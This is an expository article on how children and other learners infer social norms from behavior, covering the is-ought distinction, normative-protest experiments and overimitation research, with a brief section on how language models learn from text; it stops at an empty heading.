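# How learners infer norms from observed behavior, and when they mistake what is done for what ought to be done

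## What does it mean to mistake "is" for "ought"?

Norms are a group's informal rules about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. Children and newcomers learn many of them by watching how others behave. But people may act alike out of habit, by accident or because they happen to want the same thing, and a learner can mistake such a pattern for a rule. It is a different mistake to conclude that a practice is right because people follow it. Both mistakes can also arise in language models, which are AI systems that learn from written text.

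### One office, several kinds of pattern

A new employee notices that everyone in the office eats lunch at noon. This is a regularity, a pattern in what people do, and it doesn't imply that anyone expects or requires them to eat then. The cafeteria may open at noon, or everyone may get hungry at about the same time.

The pattern is also what social psychologists call a descriptive norm. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. A descriptive norm influences people as evidence, since if everybody goes to lunch at noon, noon is probably a sensible time to go. An injunctive norm influences people because they expect approval or rebuke, and the office would have one if colleagues thought badly of a person who ate at eleven.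 The two are easy to confuse, as Cialdini and colleagues pointed out, because people often do what they approve of.

Perhaps the staff eat at noon mainly to have company. Each would switch to one o'clock if the others did, and one o'clock would work just as well. In that case the lunch hour is a convention, like driving on the right. It is hard to find a moral rule about the hour itself, but there is one against eating a colleague's lunch from the shared refrigerator. Someone who accepts that rule has a reason to follow it no matter how many colleagues steal food.

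A visitor would see the same thing whether the noon lunch was a habit, a convention or a requirement. The three differ in what people expect of one another and in what they would do if those expectations changed.

### Conditions for a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has turned this idea into a definition. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population, for a certain type of situation, if enough members meet two conditions:

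1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of that type.
2. They prefer to follow it on condition that they hold certain expectations. They must have *empirical expectations*, the belief that enough other people follow the rule. They must also have *normative expectations*, the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it. For some individuals the second belief has to include the possibility of a sanction, that is, a reward or a punishment.

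The situation must also involve mixed motives, where everyone can gain from cooperation but each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. Keeping the office kitchen clean is an example.

Bicchieri distinguishes norms from collective habits mainly by whether people's preference to conform depends on what they expect of others. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to do so, and a neighbor without a coat would puzzle them. But those expectations don't affect anyone's decision to put on a coat, so Bicchieri classes coat-wearing as a collective habit. People adopt a fashion only if they think others are adopting it, but nobody blames those who ignore it, so normative expectations are missing. Bicchieri reserves "descriptive norm" for cases like fashion, while Cialdini and colleagues use the term for any common behavior. Experimental work usually follows the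 wider usage.

Bicchieri's account of conventions starts from David Lewis's 1969 definition of them as equilibria of coordination games. Nobody does better by being the only one to depart from the pattern, and at least one other pattern would have been just as stable. Moral norms differ because they require, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. Other people's obedience to a moral rule is not a good reason to obey it. Bicchieri concedes that the commitment can break down in practice, for instance in a community where murder has become daily.

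The definition has two consequences for anyone learning norms by watching. First, the same conduct can have a different status in different groups. Casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, while a Los Angeles gang may punish members who break its dress code. Second, a norm can exist even if people are rarely seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving people, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to return. They avoided acting on the norm of reciprocity, but only that norm explains why they made the repairs at night.

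The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents both this definition and an alternative from Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors. In their account, a group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members personally hold the relevant attitude and a significant proportion know this. The two accounts differ when people misjudge one another's attitudes. If every employee privately thinks the noon rule is pointless but believes that all the others insist on it, the rule can still be in force by Bicchieri's conditions, but it is not by Brennan's, since too few people hold the attitude. On either account, a record of who ate when would not be enough to show whether the rule was in force.

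### Hume's point

Philosophers usually trace the gap between "is" and "ought" to a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then pass without warning to statements that use "ought" and "ought not". He said that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and asked how anyone could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind.

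Hume's law is a claim about logic, which Gillian Russell states in *How to Prove Hume's Law* as the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. For example, suppose that everyone in an office eats at noon and that everyone there disapproves of eating at any other time. Both premises are descriptive, since the second only reports people's attitudes. They do not entail that a new employee ought to eat at noon. Adding the premise that people ought to respect their colleagues' wishes about lunch makes the argument valid, but that premise is normative.

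Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, argues that Hume denied only that an "ought" can be derived from an "is" by logic alone. Similarly, "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" without the definition of a bachelor. Hume did not deny that definitions might connect moral words with facts, and he himself defined virtue by the approval it draws from a spectator. Whether any such definition is correct is a separate dispute.

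Even the narrow claim needed repair, because in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior produced counterexamples to it. One can be adapted to the office. "The staff eat at noon" entails "Either the staff eat at noon or everyone ought to wear a hat". If the longer sentence counts as normative, an "ought" has followed from an "is". If it counts as descriptive, then adding the descriptive premise that the staff do not eat at noon entails that everyone ought to wear a hat. In a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) describes Russell's response. She counts a set of premises as descriptive if changing the standard of what is ideal cannot change whether the premises are true. No normative conclusion follows from such a set unless the premises guarantee that conclusion under every standard. The first half of Prior's dilemma falls under this exception, and in the second half the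 premises, taken together, are not descriptive.

Russell has proved this version of the law, although philosophers such as Philippa Foot and John Searle rejected earlier forms of it. The proof does not show that moral claims only express feelings. As Pigden notes, a similar barrier prevents us from deducing claims about all things from claims about particular things, and nobody concludes from this that universal claims cannot be true.

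### Two steps and three errors

A learner whose only evidence is behavior can infer that the group has a rule, and then infer from the rule's existence that it is right.

Whether the office has a noon rule is a question of social fact. If it does, the rule is a norm in force, meaning that the group holds it and expects its members to follow it. Such a rule can still be pointless or unjust. This is easy to miss because "You have to eat at noon here" sounds like an endorsement, but a colleague who finds the rule silly can say the same words just to report it.

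This conclusion doesn't follow logically either, since any number of noon lunches is compatible with there being no rule. But evidence can strengthen or weaken it, as with any other generalization. The employee can ask, or wait to see what happens when somebody goes at eleven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), learners must recognize that a rule governs the behavior and then work out what the rule is. The noon pattern fits "eat at noon", but also "eat together" or "do not leave before the manager does". Prohibitions are harder to detect, because when people obey them there is usually nothing to observe.

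*False norm inference* is the error of concluding that a group has a rule when it has none. Adults can misjudge even groups they belong to. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord questioned said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. The landlords may have been less willing in practice than they said. Still, anyone who relied on their estimates would have inferred a rule against renting to unmarried couples that none of those interviewed said they followed.

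Only the step from "the group has this rule" to "the rule is right" crosses the gap Hume identified between "is" and "ought." *Unwarranted endorsement* is the error of concluding that a rule or practice is right because people have it. Discrimination against women and minorities has often been a norm, and a learner who took a norm's existence as its justification would have approved of it. A learner can also conclude that a behavior is right because it is common, without thinking of a rule.

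Someone can approve of a common practice without error if they have a reason besides its being common. The employee may find that a shared lunch hour keeps the phones staffed for the rest of the day, and approve of it for that reason. What people do can also affect what someone ought to do to achieve a goal. Where everyone drives on the right, a person who wants to avoid killing anybody ought to drive on the right. Bicchieri calls this a prudential "ought" and distinguishes it from an obligation.

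The reverse error is *idealized description*, reporting what people approve of as if it were what they do. Someone who learned about the office from its handbook might say that the staff eat at noon when half of them eat at their desks at two. The risk is greatest for private conduct. A group may praise abstinence before marriage while many members quietly break the rule, and if they use contraception, outsiders will see little evidence that they do.

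### Predicting, copying, enforcing and endorsing

A person who has noticed the noon pattern can make predictions from it, copy it, enforce it on others or endorse it. People often do several of these together, but evidence of one is not evidence of the next.

Predicting what people will do requires no opinion about what they should do. A courier who learns that the front desk is empty at noon can come at eleven without having a view on when the staff should eat. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, contrast such statistical expectations about what people will do with normative expectations about what they should do. If the courier is surprised to find someone at the desk at noon, the surprise is evidence only of a statistical expectation.

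People can copy others even when doing so breaks a rule that most people accept. In the first experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 139 visitors returned to their cars in a hospital parking garage and found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor or covered it with litter. In the littered garage, 41 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent in the clean one. The gap was wider, 54 percent against 6, when an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which the researchers thought drew the drivers' attention to the state of the floor. They had chosen littering partly because American society widely disapproves of it. They did not ask the drivers for their opinions, so the experiment shows that the drivers' behavior followed their surroundings, but not what they thought was right.

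In a 2021 replication described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more. In the original series, littering had been lowest with one piece on the ground, though the difference from a clean path was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing attention to the rule against littering reduced littering in both clean and littered places. The drivers' conduct therefore depended partly on which norm they had in mind, which is another reason not to infer approval from it.

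Many people who copy a behavior never enforce it. An employee may wear jeans every Friday without objecting to a colleague in a suit. People may also enforce a rule they don't approve of. Someone scolded for eating at eleven may warn the next newcomer and still think the rule is silly. Even people who endorse a norm may not follow it. Bicchieri describes a culture in which bribery is widespread although the law forbids corruption and many people condemn it, so knowing that someone there condemns bribes is a poor guide to whether they will pay one.

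The distinction between "is" and "ought" affects how much an experiment can show. A child who repeats an odd action has copied it, while one who protests when a puppet does it differently has tried to enforce a rule. Young children sometimes protest in this way after seeing an action once. Neither response shows that the child thinks the rule is good, or that any group has it.

### What a language model learns from

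A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numerical settings so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, people's judgments of which reply is better, or rewards for results such as a correct solution. This produces a post-trained model, which some papers call an "aligned model" and which acts as an assistant. The base model learns from what people have written, and the post-trained model also learns from what developers and raters approve of, so the two may describe the same custom differently.

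A model trained only on text learns about behavior only from what people write, and people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Office workers don't record an ordinary lunch at noon, but they do write the rule in the handbook and the complaint about the colleague who left at eleven. Many current models also learn from images or from carrying out tasks on computers, but much of their information about human customs still comes from writing.

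Wording offers some help in telling "is" from "ought". "People never eat on the bus" is a claim about frequency that someone could check, whereas "You should not eat on the bus" is an instruction. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system around this difference, using hand-written rules rather than a language model. The system stores how common each behavior is separately from how people judge it, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and forbidden. Its mathematics also allows for ambiguous evidence. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody objects. Throwing shells might be required there or merely allowed, and the system can count the evidence toward "one or the other" without dividing it between them.

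Language models do not come with separate entries for what people do and what they ought to do. They learn whatever helps them predict text, and writers often don't mark the difference. For example, "We eat at noon here" may be a description of the office or a reprimand.

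## How little evidence does a child need to see a rule?

Three-year-olds often correct the way other people play. Psychologists call this normative protest when a child objects that an action is wrong, or "not how it's done", even though it makes no difference to the child. Children this young are hard to interview about rules, so researchers have used their protests to find out which rules they believe in. In one experiment, some children protested after seeing an adult push a piece of junk across a table once.

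### Games with a right way to play

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) introduced the method in *The Sources of Normativity*. An adult showed two- and three-year-olds a game with a made-up name, "daxing", in which the player used a wooden bat to push a block across a Styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. Then a hand puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control tasks, the adult presented both actions as equally good and named no game, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

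When tilting was a mistake, three-year-olds told Max far more often that he was doing it wrong. Two-year-olds objected more in that case too, but the difference was clear only when the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!"

In a second experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues taught three-year-olds a different block game and varied only what Max said he would do. The children objected when he said he would play the game and then just built with the blocks, but they hardly ever objected when he said he would rather build and did the same thing. They understood that the rule applied only to someone playing the game.

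The adult had named the game, played it with these children and, in the first experiment, pointed out an error, so the children did not have to infer a rule from behavior alone. There was a right way to play, and they had learned it.

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) removed most of these cues. An adult performed an action with unfamiliar objects in front of 64 three-year-olds, without naming it or suggesting there was a right way to do it. For half the children, the adult made eye contact and used the child's name. For the others, he was a stranger working at a separate table. In each group, he either handled the objects confidently, as if he knew them, or looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up.

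When Max later used the objects differently, the children protested on average in 2.47 of four trials if the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 if he had seemed to be inventing. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no difference. This counts against the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what they are shown as general knowledge.

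The children also copied the confident adult more often, so they might have objected to Max only because he did something different from what they had just done. The researchers therefore looked at the trials on which a child had copied the action in full. Children protested on 70 percent of these trials after watching the confident adult and on 42 percent after watching the inventing one, so copying cannot explain the whole difference. But when children had not copied the action at all, they protested on only one trial out of 20.

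A confident manner is some evidence of a custom, because people tend to be practiced at things that others around them also do. About half of the children who saw the puzzled adult also objected at least once, which is harder to explain. Schmidt and colleagues conceded that the warm-up games, in which Max made obvious mistakes such as drawing with the wrong end of a pencil, might have made the children alert to mistakes. They also suggested that young children might be "promiscuous normativists", who see rules in almost anything adults do.

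### One action with a piece of junk

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested this suggestion in two experiments. Each had 48 children aged 36 to 40 months, from daycare centers in a German city. The researchers divided them equally among three conditions:

- **Pedagogical:** an adult sitting with the child made eye contact, said "Look!" and performed an action on purpose.
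- **Intentional:** a stranger at a separate table performed the same action on purpose, without looking at the child.
- **Accidental:** the stranger made the same movement by mistake and said "Oops!"

Max slept through all this. An adult then said only "Now you can have that," and the child had a turn with the objects. When Max woke up, he got the same result, or nearly the same, by a different method. In one task, the adult had pushed an object forward with the flat end of a piece of wood, while Max laid the wood on top of the object to push it.

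In the first experiment, the adult took the objects out of her own bag and seemed surprised by them. Some tools were manufactured, and others were natural objects, such as a branch with a hooked end. The children protested more when the tool was manufactured, but they distinguished deliberate from accidental actions with both kinds.

If an adult takes objects from her own bag, a child might still think she chose them for some purpose. So in the second experiment, an adult pretended to find junk on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell and a torn sandwich wrapper, and put it in a trash bag. After the warm-up, she said she had nothing else with her. Then she or the stranger looked into the trash bag, took out some junk, laughed and did something with it.

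Each child had four trials. The table gives the average number on which a child protested.

| Condition | Experiment 1: objects from the adult's bag | Experiment 2: junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Intentional | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments the children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidental ones (p = .022 and p = .025). The pedagogical and intentional conditions did not differ significantly. Schmidt and colleagues called the children's behavior promiscuous normativity, meaning a readiness to infer a general rule from very little evidence. In a later review, *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (2023), Schmidt and Rakoczy wrote that children almost seem to assume that social actions follow norms unless something indicates otherwise.

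The significance tests pooled the two deliberate conditions and compared them with the accidental one. The article reports no separate test of the intentional condition against the accidental one, although that comparison would show most directly what children infer when nobody is teaching them.

### Did the children commit a fallacy?

Schmidt and colleagues wrote that the children "committed the is-ought fallacy". This goes beyond their evidence in several ways.

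Children did not protest in most trials. In the second experiment, the 16 children in the intentional condition averaged 0.81 protests each, or 13 in about 64 trials, compared with three protests among the 16 children in the accidental condition. The published averages and standard deviations imply that six to eight children in the intentional condition protested at least once, compared with three in the accidental condition. So at least half of the children who saw a stranger do something deliberate with junk never objected when Max did it differently.

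The researchers also counted several kinds of response as protest. A trial scored one point if the child used words such as "wrong" or "should", gave a command ("Push it with this one!"), demonstrated the adult's action to Max, or told an adult that Max was doing it differently. The researchers combined these responses because, in their view, each treats the adult's action as the standard. But Rakoczy and colleagues had warned in 2008 that commands are ambiguous, because a child may simply prefer one action to another. Demonstrations are ambiguous too. Max had been asleep, so a child who said "Like this!" may have been showing him what he had missed. The article reports only the combined score, so it is unclear how many children said anything about what Max *should* do.

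Even a child who did say "You should do it like this" did not necessarily commit a fallacy. It would be a fallacy to go straight from what the adult did to what Max ought to do. But the child may have reasoned that the adult handled the snail shell this way on purpose, so this is probably how people handle it. This conclusion about a social fact was false, because the experimenters had made the action up, but a child who reached it this way inferred a false norm without confusing "is" and "ought".

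If the child also assumes that people should do things in the customary way, it follows that Max should too. The experimenters did not ask the children why Max was wrong or whether the rule was a good one, so we can't tell from the protests whether they assumed this. A child might also use "should" to report a rule without endorsing it. At the end of the article, Schmidt and colleagues describe the children as constructing a norm that exists neither in the adult's mind nor in the culture. That description attributes to the children a false belief about a group, which fits the results better than a logical fallacy does.

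The researchers wrote that children cannot be treating every deliberate action they see as a rule. They expected children to see a rule when an action is deliberate but arbitrary, with no visible purpose beyond itself. If an adult opens a window in a hot room, a child can see why and has less reason to look for a rule behind it.

In the article's abstract, however, they say that children see these rules as applying to everyone equally. The experiments could not show this, because they had only one rule-breaker. An earlier study suggests otherwise. In 2012, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to moral violations by anyone.

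Schmidt and colleagues suggested that protest rates were low because some children were too shy to speak up. They added that the rates were comparable to those in similar studies, including some in which an adult had made it clear in words that there was a right way to act. The first 2008 experiment gives the shyness explanation some support, since children who had corrected Max more often in the warm-up also protested more in the main tasks. But each 2016 experiment had already excluded three children because they never helped or corrected the puppet in the warm-up, which probably removed some of the shyest. And shyness could explain why a child who saw a rule said nothing, but it is no evidence that the silent children saw one. Schmidt and Rakoczy acknowledge that a lack of protest is inconclusive.

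If the warm-up had simply taught the children to correct Max, they should have corrected him just as often in the accidental condition, but they did so less often. This difference also makes it unlikely that they just disliked his method. Still, a child who hears "Oops!" has little reason to copy the action, and in the 2011 experiment children who had not copied an action almost never protested. The 2016 article does not report what the children did with the objects before Max took his turn, so some of them may have been defending their own way of playing.

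### What a protest can show

*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) argues that even "That's wrong!" is weak evidence on its own that a child sees a rule. When Max broke a rule in the daxing game, he also disregarded what an adult had shown, did something other than what he had announced, and may have seemed unable to perform the action properly. A child could have been objecting to any of these.

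In one experiment with Turkish two- and three-year-olds, a puppet tried to play properly but could not hold the stick. The children offered it more help, but they were no less likely to make the comments that researchers code as normative protest. In that setting, "You have to do it like this" could just be advice. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that, in warm-up games, children also say things like "You can't do it like this" when a puppet makes a practical mistake.

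Some of these explanations do not fit the junk experiment. Max broke no promise, and his method worked. But he didn't do what an adult had done, and a child could have thought Max didn't know the adult's method.

Brandl and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a rule that children already knew. They acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom could answer questions about traffic lights correctly. When a figure crossed the road on red, only five children said anything, and only one of them used words such as "not allowed". More children, 15, spoke up when a figure didn't do what it had announced, saying it would cross the road but walking across a yard instead.

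The result supports Schmidt and colleagues on one point, since a child can know a rule well and say nothing when someone breaks it. But it suggests that the number of protests is a poor measure of how many children see a rule. Brandl and colleagues conclude that protest can help confirm that a child understands norms, but cannot establish it on its own.

They also thought children might hold back because they were watching a story rather than taking part, so the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for 32 children. Fifteen children objected in normative language, a rate the researchers judged similar to that in the 2008 study. This partial replication by an outside group lacked the control condition, so it cannot show that the children were reacting specifically to a mistake.

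*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, which is that the rules defining a game are not social norms. The rules of chess determine what counts as chess. Similarly, a child who says "That's not daxing" may be correcting Max's use of a word, without thinking about what people expect of one another. The objection applies more to the 2008 experiments than to the later ones, in which the adults did not name the action.

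No independent replication of the 2016 junk experiment appears to have been published. The psychologist Michael Tomasello co-authored all three main protest studies and the three studies described next. An outside group could settle much of the uncertainty by repeating the junk experiment with more children and reporting each kind of protest separately.

### Teaching, wording and self-made rules

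Children do not seem to need teaching to protest when others act differently, but teaching may make them slower to give up a rule. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) had an adult perform two new actions, either as a demonstration for the child or alone at another table. Five puppets then took turns using a different method from the adult's, so each one gave a child who had inferred a rule another reason to doubt it.

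The 48 three-year-olds protested about equally at the first puppet, whether or not the adult had been teaching them. At the second puppet, those who had been taught used normative language on an average of 0.42 tasks out of two, compared with 0.13 for the others, or about ten normative protests versus three. The groups did not differ in commands and hints, and from the third puppet on there was no significant difference in any type of protest. The adult also named the action ("Now I'm daxing") in both conditions, so the study does not show how long children would hold on to a rule they had inferred from behavior alone.

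Wording can affect what children do themselves. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged about three and a half to set up a pretend tea party at Duke University in the United States. Each child first picked a favorite plate, cup, tea and snack from several options. Then a person on a video call, either an adult or a six-year-old girl, recommended a less appealing option for each item. For two of the items the person described a custom ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack"), and for the other two a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack").

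Out of two trials, the children gave up their own choice for the recommended one an average of 0.56 times when they heard about a custom and 0.37 times when they heard about a preference. The second figure was no higher than chance. The sentence about the custom said only what the group always does, without a "should", so some children acted on a description of a regularity. But when a puppet later ignored the recommendations, the children protested only 6 percent of the time, which gives little sign that they thought other people had to follow the custom.

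It is also unclear which words mattered, because the two sentences differed in whether they mentioned the group, said "we" or "I", said "always" or "today", and referred to a kind of snack or a particular one. Li and colleagues had a six-year-old speak to test whether children were simply obeying adults. The custom influenced children more than the preference did, whether the speaker was the six-year-old or an adult. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that an older child may have authority too, and that an adult host repeated every recommendation.

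Children also enforce rules they have just made up. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think of a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then played with it differently. The five-year-olds protested at similar rates whether they had worked out the game with others or had invented and played it entirely alone. Three-year-olds also protested, but less often. Whether the experimenters had asked for a game with rules or just a way to play did not seem to matter.

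A child who invents a game alone has no reason to think that any group already plays it that way. Perhaps these children believed that inventing the game gave them the right to set its rules, as it might among adults, or perhaps they just wanted the newcomer to play their way. In either case, they protested without inferring an existing rule from anyone's behavior. Some of the children who corrected Max over a snail shell may have done the same.

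## Do children copy useless actions because they think they should?

Preschool children who watch an adult open a box often copy steps that visibly do nothing to open it. Psychologists call this overimitation. Children may do it because they think there is a rule about how to open the box, which may also be why they correct a puppet. But they might also copy because they think the step is useful, because copying everything is usually a good way to learn, or because they want to be like the adult. Experiments since 2005 suggest that more than one of these explanations is right, and that researchers can't tell from the copying alone which applies to a particular child.

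### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two boxes that worked the same way, one opaque and one clear. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door with a reward in a tube behind it. An adult tapped the bolt with a stick, removed the bolt and pushed the stick into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. None of these actions helped to get the reward. The adult then opened the door, pushed the stick into the front hole and pulled out the reward. With the clear box, observers could see that the barrier kept the stick away from the tube.

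Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland watched the demonstration three times before their first turn. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and then they switched. The researchers calculated the share of each participant's stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

For chimpanzees that started with the opaque box, the median share was 59 percent, and it fell to 6 percent when they moved to the clear box. Chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole, even after they moved to the opaque box. The children's medians were between 71 and 80 percent with both boxes, in either order.

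In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and left the room during their turns, but they still copied her.

Tennie (2010) doubts that the chimpanzees imitated at all, even with the opaque box. Poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have learned only where to poke. The comparison with children is also uneven, because the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species. But *‘Over-imitation’* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, reports similar results from later studies of other apes, including orangutans. The review uses the term "over-imitation" only when the learner can see that a step is unnecessary. If the box is opaque, copying everything is a sensible way to find out how it works.

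### Telling children to skip the useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behavior "overimitation" and tried hard to prevent it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An adult might tap a plastic jar with a feather, then unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur. The child had to say which action was "silly" and got lavish praise for a correct answer.

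The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again including a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. The children did the useless step far more often than 62 other children who had seen no demonstration. Those who had been best at spotting silly actions copied as much as the rest.

Next, the adult told the children that the study was over. He pretended to be in a hurry and asked them to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three objects, the children performed the useless step about as often as before. On the third, they did it less often, but still about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

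In another experiment, the adult warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They copied the useless step about as often as the children in the first experiment, who had no warning. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions on a new object cause the result. A child who believes that a step works will not skip it when told to skip useless steps.

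The warning may still have had some effect. Each child worked with only one of two objects, so there were about 15 children per object, too few to detect a moderate drop. The result of the pretended ending is also in doubt. Hoehl and colleagues cite a 2015 study by McGuigan and Robertson in which most children copied the useless steps during the experiment but used the efficient method after it was officially over.

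### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a child might perform a useless step:

- **Misread cause:** the child thinks the step helps to open the box. If so, copying should stop when the step clearly can't have any effect.
- **Copy first, refine later:** the child copies all deliberate actions because most of them have a purpose, and drops the useless ones later. Children should then copy almost anyone, and copy less after they learn a shorter way.
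- **Affiliation:** the child wants to be like the adult or to share the activity. Copying should then depend on who the adult is and whether that person is present.
- **Norm:** the child thinks the step is part of how people properly open the box. The child should then object when someone else leaves it out.

Only the last of these explanations involves inferring a rule. The explanations are compatible, since a child could copy one step for one reason and the next for another.

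### Do children think the step works?

Hoehl and colleagues describe another experiment by Lyons and colleagues that supports the first explanation. An adult performed a useless action on a second container, which held no reward. Five-year-olds copied the action when a bridge connected this container to the one with the reward, but when the bridge was broken, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. If they had been copying only to please the adult or to follow a rule, the bridge should not have mattered.

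Children may also copy useless steps because they assume that everything an adult does with a useful tool is useful. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, a 2021 study, found more copying when the adult used the same tool for the useful and the useless steps. Children also copied more if they had already failed at the task, which gave them more reason to trust the demonstration.

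Many children don't claim that the useless step works. In a 2011 experiment, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds what they were going to do with a box and why. The children could explain the useful step. Only 10 percent gave a causal reason for the useless one, and the others could not say why they would do it. They may still have believed that it worked without being able to put that belief into words.

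In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used objects so simple that there was little to misunderstand. A demonstrator might unclip the fastenings of a box, tap the lid twice with a finger, then take off the lid and remove a toy duck. An experimenter told the 94 children, aged five to eight, to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Even so, 62 percent copied at least one of five useless actions. Those who watched a live demonstrator copied 2.9 on average, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video.

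The children then rated each action on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. They rated the useless and useful actions further apart on trials where they had copied the useless one. That link was barely statistically significant (p = .05), and the ratings came after the copying, so performing the action may have made it seem sillier. But the result is hard to explain if the children copied because they thought tapping the lid would open the box.

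Older children in this study copied more than younger ones, although they presumably understood boxes better. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) also found that copying increased with age among preschoolers. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, cite evidence that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. If children copied only because they were confused about causes, copying should decline with age. Speidel and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the development of basic cognitive abilities, so the increase doesn't show that older children care more about rules.

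### Does it matter whom they copy?

In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, children aged four and five watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One of the adults then left. The children tended to use the method of whichever adult had stayed, so they sometimes performed the useless steps even after seeing that the box opened without them. A wish to affiliate with that adult explains this well, although the children might also have thought that she expected them to follow her method.

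Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, asked whether children would copy someone they had reason to dislike. In a German city, 61 five- and six-year-olds each colored pictures with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the adult who had torn the picture or the one who had helped performed four useless actions before using a magnetic rod to take a marble out of a clear box. Both adults left the room while the child had a turn. Another 28 children tried the box without seeing the quarrel or a demonstration.

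The table gives the number of children who performed each useless action.

| Useless action | No demonstration (28 children) | After the helper's demonstration (28) | After the picture-tearer's demonstration (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a lever on the box | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Pressing a button on the box | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Clapping | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Children performed 2.14 useless actions on average after watching the helper and 1.61 after watching the adult who had torn the picture. The difference was not statistically significant, and both averages were higher than the 0.60 for children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl infer that children at first copy actions that look like normal ways of operating a box, without considering who performed them. The groups were small, though, so children may still have been somewhat more likely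 to copy the helper.

The separate counts show how much the type of action matters. Half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever, so most of the lever-pushing was probably exploration. Pressing the button is a clearer case of copying, but a child could easily think that a button does something. Clapping and tapping could not have moved the marble, and no child did either without a demonstration. Fewer children copied these actions, but confusion about the mechanism does not easily explain why they did.

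The other adult then took out a marble without any useless actions. When the children tried again, the average fell to 1.21 for those who had first watched the helper and 0.97 for those who had first watched the picture-tearer. Only the first figure was significantly above the level without a demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl take this to suggest that children consider a model's character once they know they have a choice. But the two figures did not differ significantly, and the researchers did not find the interaction they had predicted. The drop in both groups is better supported, and it is what "copy first, refine later" predicts.

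### Copying a stranger at the zoo

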